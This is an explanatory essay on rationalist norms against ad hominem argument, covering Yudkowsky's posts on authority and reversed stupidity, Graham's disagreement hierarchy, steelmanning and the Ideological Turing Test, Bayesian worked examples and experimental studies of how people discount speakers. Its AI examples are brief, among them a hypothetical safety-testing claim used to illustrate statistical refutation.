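# Judging the argument, not the arguer: rationalist norms against ad hominem and their limits

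## What the norms say and where they came from

An *ad hominem* (Latin for "to the person") is a reply that attacks or discounts the person making an argument instead of addressing the argument. Logic textbooks have warned students against it since the late nineteenth century. In 2007 and 2008, the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Graham and Steven Kaas went further than the textbooks, with advice on how much a speaker's identity should count, how to grade a reply, and what to do with an opponent's badly built argument. Their advice shaped how people argue on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm.

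Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom wall. A surveyor with thirty years' experience looks at it for a minute and tells the owner that water is rising from the ground, citing the hundreds of similar walls he has seen. A neighbour once convicted of fraud disagrees. He points out that the patch starts near the ceiling, spreads after rain and is right behind a cracked gutter, while the foot of the wall is dry. The owner can check the neighbour's reasons by looking, but the only reason the surveyor has given is his experience.

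The surveyor could now answer without mentioning the gutter. He could insult the neighbor by calling him a crook, but nothing about the wall follows from that. If he means that a convicted fraudster may be lying about the crack, the owner can go outside and look. He could allege bias by mentioning that the neighbor's brother repairs gutters for a living, which gives the owner a reason to think the neighbor would have blamed the gutter whatever the cause. Or he could allege incompetence by saying that the neighbor has never worked on a building and cannot tell one kind of damp from another, which gives the owner a reason to expect mistakes but doesn't identify one.

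Textbooks sort these replies somewhat differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three common versions. In the abusive version, someone rejects a view because its holder has an unfavorable trait, as when a critic dismisses Thompson's plan for a wetland because police once arrested her for hunting without a license. In the circumstantial version, someone attributes a position to self-interest, as when people dismiss factory owners' studies of their own pollution. In the *tu quoque* ("you too"), someone rejects advice because the adviser doesn't follow it, as when people ignore a neighbor who recommends exercise but takes none. Thompson's plan may still be good, the studies may be sound, and exercise is still healthy. This scheme has no separate category for incompetence. According to the philosopher David Hitchcock in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*,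 textbooks usually put faults of intellect in the abusive version, along with faults of character.

In *How to Disagree*, Graham (2008) separates ad hominem from name-calling, which he ranks lowest. He places ad hominem one step higher because it "might actually carry some weight". In his example, a senator writes that senators should earn more. Replying "Of course he would say that" does not refute the senator, but it has some relevance. Graham treats the charge that an author lacks authority as a particularly useless variant of ad hominem, since good ideas often come from outsiders. If the author's ignorance led to mistakes, he recommends pointing those out.

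Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. He uses "fallacy" to mean a fairly common mistake in reasoning that deceives others, and many personal attacks are not reasoning. One of his examples comes from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Trudeau had objected that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, replied that it could make the trip with stops. Trudeau said it might not have to stop if Hees went along and breathed into the tank. Trudeau was changing the subject with a joke about drinking, not arguing that Hees was wrong about the plane.

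Hitchcock considers other attacks relevant. In 2006, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada responded to Brigitte Bardot's plea against the seal hunt by listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. Press reports had not attributed any argument to Bardot, and her plea drew attention mainly because she was famous, so it was fair to attack her standing.

Hitchcock is probably right that "fallacy" is the wrong word for most real cases. The complaint against the surveyor still holds, because the neighbor, unlike Bardot, did give an argument, and a reply can be free of logical errors and still leave an argument unanswered.

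(Older books use the phrase in another sense. For Locke, in 1689, an *argumentum ad hominem* meant pressing a man with the consequences of his own principles or concessions, which is a legitimate thing to do and involves no abuse.)

### Four pieces of advice

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, published "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" on the blog Overcoming Bias on December 12, 2007. Reversed stupidity is his name for concluding that a claim is false because foolish or disreputable people believe it. He wanted readers to stop counting a view's worst advocates against it and to look to its best ones instead. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a summary page on the forum LessWrong, adds that there are many ways to be wrong, so reversing an error rarely yields the truth.

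"Argument Screens Off Authority", reprinted on Read the Sequences, followed on the same blog that month. It grew out of the comments under the earlier post, where Yudkowsky credited the argument to a reader called Steven. One piece of evidence screens off another if, once you know the first, the second adds no information about the question. Yudkowsky applies this to speakers: if you know someone's full argument and can follow it, their credentials add very little. He wanted to explain, within ordinary probability theory, why authority and argument behave so differently when combined, even though either one alone can move a listener just as far. He did not say that authority drops to zero, and he made an exception for listeners who cannot follow the argument.

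Graham, a programmer and investor who publishes essays on his own site, observed in March 2008 that the web was turning writing into conversation, and that people who respond to a text mostly do so to disagree. He worried that more disagreement might make people angrier. Most readers could already tell name-calling from a careful refutation, so he named the stages in between. His disagreement hierarchy runs from DH0, name-calling, to DH6, refuting the central point. He hoped it would help readers see through forceful but empty writing and help writers notice when they were producing it. He also expected it to make people less mean, since someone with a real point to make doesn't need to be mean.

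In 2008, in a few sentences on his blog Black Belt Bayesian, Kaas distinguished between wanting to be on the right side of a dispute and wanting to produce truth. A person with the first aim refutes opponents' arguments, while a person with the second "will fix your opponents' arguments for them" and then has to face the repaired version. Kaas had no name for this, as a comment under *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* points out. It was later called steelmanning, the opposite of attacking a straw man, and it means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent did not give that version. According to the LessWrong post *Better Disagreement*, Kaas's blog also added the advice to the top of Graham's ranking, as DH7. A footnote in the post mentions that people sometimes call the improved argument a "steel man". People on the forum have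 since disagreed about whether steelmanning is a good habit, and Yudkowsky is among the doubters.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about human rationality. Its main contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky came to the subject through AI. Around 2001 he had set up a mailing list, but its members frustrated him because he thought they couldn't reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, and failed. He then worked directly on AI safety but made less progress than he wanted. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching rationality because he thought AI-safety research needed it and hoped a community would grow that could supply more researchers.

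Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias became the starting material for LessWrong in early 2009. LessWrong's own history dates this to February, while the Effective Altruism Forum dates it to early March. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog. Activity on LessWrong declined after about 2013 and recovered when a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. Yudkowsky's posts, about 700 in all, are known as the Sequences, and newcomers are still told to read them. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator compares knowing their main ideas to knowing calculus at a mathematics conference.

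The site's focus on AI has much to do with its founder. According to the guide, one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" in 2009 was that rationality would help people think about AI, at a time when most people found it weird to think AI might soon be powerful and dangerous. According to LessWrong's welcome page, many members became convinced years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future, and the people who run the site work on the site mainly for that reason. The page also notes that LessWrong shares an integrated system with the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

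This history gives some reason to examine the norms more closely. People with an unfashionable thesis benefit from rules that prestige hardly matters once an argument has been stated and that a view's odd followers don't count against it. But rejecting the rules because they benefit their proponents would be a textbook circumstantial ad hominem, since whether the rules are right depends on the reasoning behind them.

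Reading time is scarce, and LessWrong allocates it partly by a writer's track record. Its voting system lets readers score a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, which fits the norms well, but a vote from a user with a long record of upvotes can count for more than a newcomer's. Moderators also review every new user's first post before it appears, and the guide acknowledges that an established writer can get away with a slow, literary opening that a newcomer should avoid.

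### Evidence, belief and reply

The norms rest on a particular idea of evidence. A fact is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the fact if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the fact if the claim is false)

The new odds on the claim are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, one below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

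In the damp wall example, the neighbor might say only "it's the gutter" and give no reasons. A neighbor with nothing to gain might say this 80 times in 100 when the gutter was at fault and 20 times in 100 when it was not, a ratio of 4. An owner who began at even odds should now hold odds of four to one, or an 80% probability, that the gutter is at fault. Then the owner learns about the brother. A neighbor whose family might get the repair job could blame the gutter 90 times in 100 when it was at fault and 60 times in 100 when it was not. The ratio is now only 1.5, so even odds become three to two, or 60%.

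So the charge of bias takes away most of the force of the neighbor's word, but it doesn't turn his word into evidence that the gutter is sound. For that, the ratio would have to fall below 1, meaning he would have to blame gutters more often when they were fine than when they leaked. Yudkowsky later made the same point about flying saucers, arguing that embarrassing believers count against the presence of aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011).

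A fact about a speaker can help someone decide what to believe and still be a poor reply to the speaker's argument. That the neighbor's brother repairs gutters matters if the owner has only the neighbor's word to go on. But suppose the neighbor points out that there is a crack, that the patch spreads after rain, and that the foot of the wall is dry. If the surveyor responds by bringing up the brother, those observations are still true. The owner has learned how far to trust the neighbor's word when he no longer needs to rely on it, and nobody has shown the neighbor a mistake that he could correct or defend.

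Yudkowsky's two posts are about belief, while Graham's ranking is about replies. Graham notes that his levels describe the form of a response, and that a response at the highest level can still be completely mistaken. His ranking does not imply that a senator's interest in his own salary is irrelevant. Kaas's advice applies to both belief and replies, since someone who repairs an opponent's argument in order to answer it may find that the repaired version is right.

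When a speaker gives no argument, critics can weigh and answer only the speaker's standing, as in Bardot's case. The surveyor's case is similar. He gave his experience as his reason, so the owner may fairly ask how often he has been wrong about damp and whether his firm sells the treatment for it.

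## How much the speaker should count once you have the argument

People who know nothing about a claim except who made it should go by the speaker. A doctor is more likely than an accountant to be right about medicine, though the doctor will sometimes be wrong and the accountant right. Cook makes this case in *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011), whose title describes ad hominem arguments. The speaker's identity is a reasonable basis for a starting probability, which data should then change. According to Yudkowsky's "Argument Screens Off Authority" on Read the Sequences, that starting probability should have almost no influence once the data are in, provided the data are the speaker's whole argument and the listener can follow it.

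Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither explains his claim, and Arthur gives Barry's a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie then each make a surprising claim about physics and explain it as well as they can. David's explanation is detailed and Ernie's takes several leaps of faith, so Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%. Arthur then asks for the information he lacked. Barry and Charles produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have similar credentials. Arthur should now find Barry's claim only slightly more likely than Charles's, but he should still find David's much more likely than Ernie's.

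### From truth to argument to expert

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal chain:

truth → good arguments → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and those arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, which is a sign that the claim is true. Someone who has already seen the arguments doesn't need the expert's belief as a sign that they exist. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and wets the sidewalk. A pedestrian who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. One who knows that the sprinkler is on should give a 90% chance, and learning that it is night shouldn't change that.

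The algebra is short. Let T mean that the claim is true, A that a good argument for it exists, and E that the expert endorses it. P(T | A) is the probability of T given A. For someone who already has the argument, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | A, E) = P(T | A) × P(E | T, A) ÷ P(E | A)

In the chain, truth affects the expert only through the argument. Among claims with a good argument behind them, then, the expert endorses true ones exactly as often as false ones. That makes P(E | T, A) equal to P(E | A), so the two cancel:

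P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

Suppose a museum owns an unsigned portrait, and its curator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain well-known painter made it. If he did, there is an 80% chance that the archives hold a strong argument for the attribution, such as a bill and an inventory that match the picture. If he didn't, there is a 10% chance that they hold an argument that looks just as good. An expert on the painter endorses the attribution 90% of the time when such an argument exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

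If the curator hears only that the expert endorses the attribution, she has to allow for both possibilities about the papers. The chance of an endorsement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if the portrait is genuine and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, which takes her from 20% to 41%. If she sees only the papers, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and she should go to 67%. If she sees the papers and also hears the endorsement, the 0.9s cancel in (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) = 8, so she should stay at 67%. She should stay there even if the expert rejects the attribution.

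The expert has read the papers too, so a curator who treats the expert and the papers as separate pieces of evidence counts the papers twice. She would multiply 2.8 by 8 and end up at 85%. Anyone who sets a starting probability by the speaker, as Cook suggests, and then adds the full force of the speaker's argument makes the same mistake.

### When the speaker still matters

Experts usually know more than they put into their arguments. Suppose there might be evidence against the attribution that the curator hasn't seen but the expert would know about, such as a type of canvas that the painter seldom used. The chance that such evidence exists is 10% if the portrait is genuine and 60% if it isn't, whatever the archives hold. Given the papers, the expert endorses the attribution 90% of the time if there is no such evidence and 20% of the time if there is.

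Her opinion now carries information that the papers don't. Given the papers, the chance that she endorses a genuine portrait is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the chance that she endorses a misattributed one is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. With the same papers in hand, the curator should go from 67% confidence that the portrait is genuine to 78% if she endorses it, and to 40% if she rejects it.

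The curator can remove this dependence by asking the expert for her reasons. If the expert points to the canvas, the curator's confidence should drop to 25%. If there turns out to be no counterevidence, it should rise to 82%. Either way, the curator now knows everything the expert's opinion depended on, so the opinion gives her no further evidence.

Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence the listener hasn't seen, and that hearing the evidence they did consider doesn't remove this advantage. He adds that judging a single step of an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had about fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But he considers the advantage slight and easy for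 a stronger argument to overcome, and mentions that he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books. The advantage is larger in the portrait example. Its size depends on how likely the expert is to know something decisive that the listener doesn't, which varies a lot by subject.

The listener also has to be able to follow the argument. A sound proof and a good imitation look alike to someone who can't, and the author's standing is one of the few ways to tell them apart. In the comments under "Argument Screens Off Authority", Yudkowsky gives global warming as a case where his advice doesn't apply. He writes that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust, because so many observations bear on the question.

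A further condition is that the speaker didn't select the argument to persuade. The papers in the museum's archives had a ratio of 8 because papers that good seldom turn up for a misattributed portrait. Suppose instead that a dealer who wants to sell the portrait assembles the file, searching until he finds documents that fit and leaving out those that don't. If he can put together an impressive file for 90% of genuine portraits and 60% of the others, the ratio is only 1.5, and the curator should raise her probability that the portrait is genuine from 20% to 27%. She has his argument in front of her, but his motive still affects how far it should move her. Most arguments present a sample of the available evidence, so it matters who chose the sample. A valid mathematical proof is an exception, because it is valid whatever its author hoped to gain.

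These conditions seldom all hold. Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the same post that only a few technical fields have full technical cases and a sizable audience able to understand them, and that even there people rarely bother to present them. The arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them, so what looks like a full case usually isn't one. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments, and that even experts follow the crowd and let mathematical errors go unnoticed. He still thought it a mistake to believe a layman's plausible words over mathematics one can't understand, but he generally recommended relying more on argument wherever possible.

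In 2024 another commenter on the post argued that many people now make the opposite mistake. Popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts do, and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. A partial check may miss a single flaw that ruins the argument. Both views may be right, since Yudkowsky was thinking partly of experts who defer to one another and the commenter was thinking of the general public. But the commenter's point is serious for anyone applying the norm, because people who can't follow an argument often don't know it.

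The derivation is still valid after Hanson's objection, but it describes only an ideal case. The less of the argument a listener has or can check, the more the speaker should count.

### Foolish believers

Some people would believe in flying saucers whether or not any existed. Their belief has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the error of reversed stupidity is to treat it as evidence against flying saucers. Hearing that *only* foolish people believe something does count against it, because it implies that competent people have considered the claim and rejected it, which they would do more often if it were false. The evidence comes from the competent people, so if they have never looked into the claim, the lack of competent believers means little.

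Scott Alexander thought that Yudkowsky had overstated the point. His example in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* involves two respected Mormon archaeologists who publish on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound about equally crazy, but Alexander would give much more attention to the one about Zulus. Mormons have a religious motive for believing in the Israelite ancestry, so a Mormon might well announce evidence for it even if there were none. There is no known motive for believing that Zulus came from Australia, so the archaeologist who claims it has probably found some evidence. If Alexander then learned that a large community of Mormons read their scripture as teaching the Zulu connection, he would lose much of his interest in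 the Zulu paper.

The Zulu claim might start with a 5% chance of being true. If an archaeologist with no known motive is ten times as likely to announce such evidence when the claim is true as when it is false, her announcement raises that chance to 34%. If she would have announced it in either case, the chance stays at 5%. Someone who heard about the paper first and the scripture second would go up to 34% and then rightly drop back to 5%. Alexander says that in this sense reversed stupidity is intelligence, but he agrees that it can only cancel support the claim had gained from testimony, and can't push the claim below the 5% it had before anyone spoke.

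A commenter on his post pointed out that a pathological liar may be anti-reliable, meaning more likely to assert a thing when it is false. If a speaker is three times as likely to assert the Zulu claim when it is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1/3, and hearing the assertion should lower the claim's probability from 5% to 1.7%. On claims that are as likely to be true as false, such a speaker's assertions would be wrong three times out of four.

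People like this are probably rare, since avoiding the truth so consistently takes some knowledge of it. A poor record isn't enough to identify them. The archaeologist with a ratio of 10 would be wrong about two in three of the 5% claims she announced, but her word would still be good evidence for each of them.

Another commenter on Alexander's post described a more common way for a group's enthusiasm to count against its claim. If many motivated people have spent years looking for evidence and found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. Their motive matters only because it made them search hard.

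### Do people discount speakers correctly?

Experiments suggest that when people have only a speaker's word to go on, they discount it on average roughly as probability theory recommends. The main exception is that they may pay too little attention to the speaker's incompetence.

*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a probability model in which the force of an endorsement depends on the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness. In two experiments, the model broadly fitted people's ratings of how convincing such endorsements were. Madsen, one of the team, extended this work to politicians in *Trump supported it?!* (2016). In July and August 2015, he asked 252 American voters how trustworthy and how politically expert they considered each of five presidential candidates, and how often honest or dishonest, expert or inexpert people would support good policies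 and bad ones. The participants then read short dialogues about an unnamed policy. One speaker had no idea whether it was good, which set the prior at 50%, and the other reported that a candidate had publicly supported or attacked it.

Participants, far more of whom were Democrats than Republicans, gave the policy a 65% chance of being good, on average, after hearing that Bernie Sanders supported it. The average was 31% after they heard that Donald Trump supported it, and 64% after they heard that he had attacked it. Madsen calculated his predictions from the participants' own estimates, without adjusting the model to fit their conclusions. The predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in average beliefs. They accounted for less of the variation in individual beliefs, 46% when a candidate supported the policy and 32% when a candidate attacked it, partly because some participants seem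 to have misunderstood the questions about probabilities.

The participants' own estimates account for the drop to 31%, which looks like reversed stupidity. On average, they thought an untrustworthy person with no expertise would support a good policy 18% of the time and a bad one 71% of the time. They rated Trump about 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. Combining these averages gives his support a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, which lowers the probability that a policy is good from 50% to 31%, the figure they gave. Their conclusion followed from treating him as anti-reliable. But Madsen's test can't show whether the estimates were right. Someone who wrongly assumed that fools nearly always back bad policies would make the error Yudkowsky warned about and still match the model perfectly.

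*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared personal attacks with criticism of the evidence. The researchers gave 439 American college students twelve unfamiliar scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma had found that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six claims alone and six followed by an attack, one of each kind in the table below. The students rated their attitude to the truth of each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. The table shows how far each kind of attack shifted the average rating from that of claims seen alone, and negative numbers mean less favor.

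| What participants read about Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| His study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His degree is from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
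| Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues expected attacks on the data to do the most damage, but the first four attacks had effects too similar to tell apart statistically. The attacks on competence had no reliable effect.

Much of this is defensible, because the participants had no data to examine, only a sentence reporting Dr. Martinez's conclusion. His honesty and income were therefore relevant. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people stop caring about the speaker once they have a full argument. It is odder that fabricating data in an earlier paper did at least as much harm as fabricating the data behind the claim itself, since an earlier fraud only makes a new one more likely. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a single attack may remove most of the trust that people can lose.

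The indifference to competence is harder to defend, because a sloppy researcher's findings are more likely to be wrong. Madsen's participants did take competence into account. By their average estimates, support from an honest expert had a ratio of about 3.6, from an honest non-expert about 1.4, and from a dishonest expert about 0.6. They thought dishonesty worse than ignorance, as the participants in the foot-powder experiment apparently did. Perhaps readers of the scientific claims were indifferent to competence because they assumed that even a sloppy researcher with a poor degree knew far more about the subject than they did.

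Other experiments indicate that people do consider whether a personal attack is relevant, and that they weigh an argument's content together with its source. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, asked whether jurors could ignore a witness's bad character when told to, and found people very sensitive to whether an attack was relevant evidence. In two experiments by Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, the strength of an argument's content and the reliability of its source combined multiplicatively, as probability theory predicts, so a reliable source helped strong arguments more than weak ones. This makes sense when the content is itself a report, such as the result of a study the listener can't inspect.

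Scientists may weigh a researcher's methods and financial interests differently than the public does. When Barnes and colleagues tested laypeople, one sentence about consulting fees hurt credibility as much as one about a missing control group. They cite earlier research in which the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding, and suggest that the results may differ because the participants in that research were scientists. They also report that 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim that biomedicine is rife with conflicts of interest.

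## How to answer an argument you think is wrong

Suppose a researcher at an AI company writes that its new model is safe to release because it passed all 200 safety tests. A critic could reply at any of the seven levels of Graham's disagreement hierarchy.

| Level | Reply to the researcher |
|---|---|
| DH0, name-calling | "He is a corporate shill." |
| DH1, ad hominem | "Of course he thinks it's safe. The company pays his salary." |
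| DH2, responding to tone | "It is disturbing how casually he writes about safety." |
| DH3, contradiction | "The model is not safe to release." |
| DH4, counterargument | "It is not safe. Outside testers got it to write working malware last week." |
| DH5, refutation | "He writes that no earlier model passed all 200 tests. The company's own records show that last year's model did." |
| DH6, refuting the central point | "He says the model is safe because it passed 200 tests. But a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 200 with probability 13%." |

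Graham thinks DH4 is the first level at which a reply can convince, because it brings real evidence or reasoning. But the malware reply still doesn't address the tests. A commenter under *Better Disagreement* pointed out that an argument for the opposite conclusion leaves two unrefuted arguments, and each side can keep repeating its own more loudly. Correcting someone also requires showing where their argument went wrong.

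The reply about last year's model identifies a mistake, but the new model's safety doesn't depend on it. Graham warns that some people pick out minor errors in names or numbers just to discredit an opponent, which he considers closer to a sophisticated ad hominem than to refutation.

To refute the central point, the critic first has to commit to what it is. Here it is the step from 200 clean tests to a safe model. If the tests are independent and resemble the way people will use the model, a model that fails 1% of the time passes each test with probability 0.99, and all 200 with probability

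0.99^200 = 0.134

So a clean run would not be very surprising even for a model that fails once in a hundred uses. The critic can also work out how high the failure rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. Statisticians call that value of p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would fail in 15,000 of them.

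The 13% is the probability that a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 200 tests. The probability that the model does fail 1% of the time also depends on what the critic believed before the tests. A perfect model is certain to pass, so the clean run favors a perfect model over one that fails 1% of the time by a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.134, or about 7.5, which is decent evidence. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 200 tests with probability 82%, which makes the ratio only 1.2, so the tests are almost no evidence against failures that rare.

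The levels rank only the form of a reply, so a critic who misplaced a decimal point would still be replying at DH6. So would a critic who did the arithmetic correctly but didn't know that specialists had chosen the 200 hardest prompts they could think of. The failure rate in ordinary use might then be far below 1.5%. And if the outside testers really have their malware, the DH4 reply is a better reason to delay the release than any calculation. Mathematicians are used to this, since a simple counterexample can defeat a complicated proof before anyone has found the faulty step, as another commenter on *Better Disagreement* observed.

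### Can a low-level reply convince anyone?

Graham claims that the levels set an upper limit on how convincing a reply can be. A DH6 reply may fail to convince, but a reply at DH2 or below is "always unconvincing". Yet in his salary example he allows that "He's a senator" might carry some weight. These statements are consistent only if "unconvincing" means that the reply can't show what is wrong with the argument, not that it should never change a reader's mind.

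The researcher's employer matters in the same way. The DH6 reply assumes his report is accurate, but a company that profits from the release has a reason to discard failed tests as badly designed and report the rest. If there is a one-in-five chance it would do this, a model that fails 1% of the time would produce a clean report with probability 0.8 × 0.134 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.31, and the likelihood ratio in favor of a perfect model would drop from 7.5 to 3.3. So the DH1 remark should make a reader noticeably less confident in the model, although it doesn't address the step from the tests to the conclusion.

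The critic can make better use of the same suspicion by asking how many tests the company ran and who decided which ones counted, which are questions the researcher can answer. If the company published its list of tests in advance and reported every result, his salary is no longer a reason to suspect that the company left out failed tests.

Commenters on *Better Disagreement* disagreed about low-level replies such as ad hominem attacks. One defended them as a way to save time, since a reader who can't study every article may reasonably skip those by obviously biased authors. Another agreed that ad hominem attacks are some evidence, but thought people unconsciously give them far too much weight and so should avoid them. A reader can follow both by considering an author's job when choosing what to read and leaving it out of the reply.

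### How disputes end on Wikipedia

Wikipedia recommends Graham's ranking to its editors. *How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) examines whether disputes with higher-level replies end better, using 213 disputes from the Talk pages where editors discuss articles. The disputes contain 3,865 comments in total, with a median of 21 comments and an average of four participants per dispute. They come from a larger collection, described in *I Beg to Differ* (2021), that records which disputes escalated. Editors who can't reach agreement after extensive discussion may ask a volunteer to mediate, and the researchers treated such a request as a sign that the discussion had failed. About half of the disputes escalated.

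A professional annotator labeled the tactics in each comment. The team added categories to Graham's levels for derailing the discussion and for repeating an argument, so the scale for rebuttals ran from 0 to 7. They also widened his ad hominem level to cover attacks on an argument's credibility, so their figures for "personal attacks" include some comments that did not attack a person. Separate labels covered cooperative moves, such as asking a question or suggesting a compromise.

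Disputes with a lower average level escalated somewhat more often. The correlation between level and escalation was weak, at −0.19, or −0.24 with a different way of averaging, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It is unlikely to be due to chance.

The annotator found 65 cases of name-calling and 575 attacks on credibility. These attacks appeared with a counterargument 119 times, more often than they appeared alone, so someone who stops reading at the first insult will often miss an argument. Published criticism mixes levels too. *Better Disagreement* finds examples of DH1, DH2, DH4 and DH6 in a single review, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's attack on Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*.

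An attack didn't always ruin the conversation, either. de Kock and colleagues counted a dispute as recovered if somebody later offered at least a counterargument and nobody made another personal attack. Half of the disputes with attacks recovered, including 59% of those that editors settled themselves and 44% of those that escalated. But attacks tended to bring more attacks. After the first one, there was a 53% chance that the same person would attack again and a 64% chance that someone else would.

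De Kock and colleagues call the correlation empirical validation of Graham's ordering, which is too strong. A bitter subject could produce both worse replies and more requests for mediation, without either causing the other. An average also can't show whether each step up the scale helps, or whether a dispute began badly or ended badly. The researchers acknowledge that one person did the labeling and that Wikipedia's editors are unusually civil. They also measured whether editors needed a mediator, so a dispute counts as resolved even if an editor who was right may have given up.

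Their pilot work also showed that DH6 is ambiguous in a long thread, where the "central point" could mean whatever started the dispute or the main point of the latest comment. They chose the latter, so someone could score at the top of their scale while the conversation drifted from the original question.

### Repairing the argument first

At DH7, the critic improves the argument and then refutes the improved version. The researcher ran too few tests, so the critic imagines that he ran 3,000, drawn at random from real conversations, again without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.1%, and the objection about sample size would be much weaker.

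The critic needs a new objection, such as that people who want to misuse the model won't choose their prompts at random. Even if they did no better than chance, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts against a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63). If one success is enough to do serious damage, the repaired argument fails too, and running more tests of this kind won't help much. But if the worst the model can do is give a rude answer, the repaired argument may well succeed, and the critic should accept that 3,000 clean tests would justify a release.

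*Better Disagreement* gives an example from philosophy. Erik Wielenberg, an atheist, tried to fix the flaws in Dawkins's central argument against God and then argued that even the improved version fails.

The top-rated comment under *Better Disagreement* recommends keeping DH7 private at first, because the opponent may suspect a straw man and resent the help. The commenter thought critics must admit it if the repaired argument succeeds, but that announcing one that fails mostly makes them look smug. Someone replied that if the critic refutes only the original version, the opponent may later work out the repair independently and go back to the old position. That seems likely here, since the company could run another 2,800 tests and make the same announcement.

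### The dispute over steelmanning

Within ten years of Kaas's advice, several prominent writers in and around the LessWrong community had objected to steelmanning as a general habit. Rob Bensinger (2022) collects their objections and adds his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*.

The blogger Ozy Brennan published *Against Steelmanning* in 2016. Yudkowsky commented that steelmanning is not a tool for understanding people or communicating with them. He saw a use for it when someone has heard only a garbled version of an idea, such as the New Age author Deepak Chopra's account of quantum mechanics, and wants to know what an intelligent person might mean by it. Using it on someone you respect implies that their own version is about as bad as Chopra's.

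Yudkowsky recommended the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) instead. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. To pass an ITT, you must state an opponent's view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to critics begins with a similar step, restating the target's position so fairly that the target thanks you. In *Disagree well criticise well*, van Gelder (2019) pairs Dennett's advice with Graham's hierarchy.

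In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said he found it unsatisfying to deal with steelmanned versions of his arguments because they "rarely resemble my actual views". The company researcher might feel the same about the critic's 3,000 imaginary tests. If the critic had tried to state the researcher's view and asked whether it was right, the researcher might have answered that the new model is a small revision of one that the public has used for a year with few serious incidents, and that the 200 tests cover only what changed. Adding tests would never have led the critic to this argument, which may be stronger than the steelman.

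Bensinger argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that steelmanning, or replacing the belief with a better one, makes that question harder to answer. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because people get credit for arguments they never gave. He cares whether someone can describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not whether they can imitate the opponent's jargon. He still considers steelmanning useful for brainstorming.

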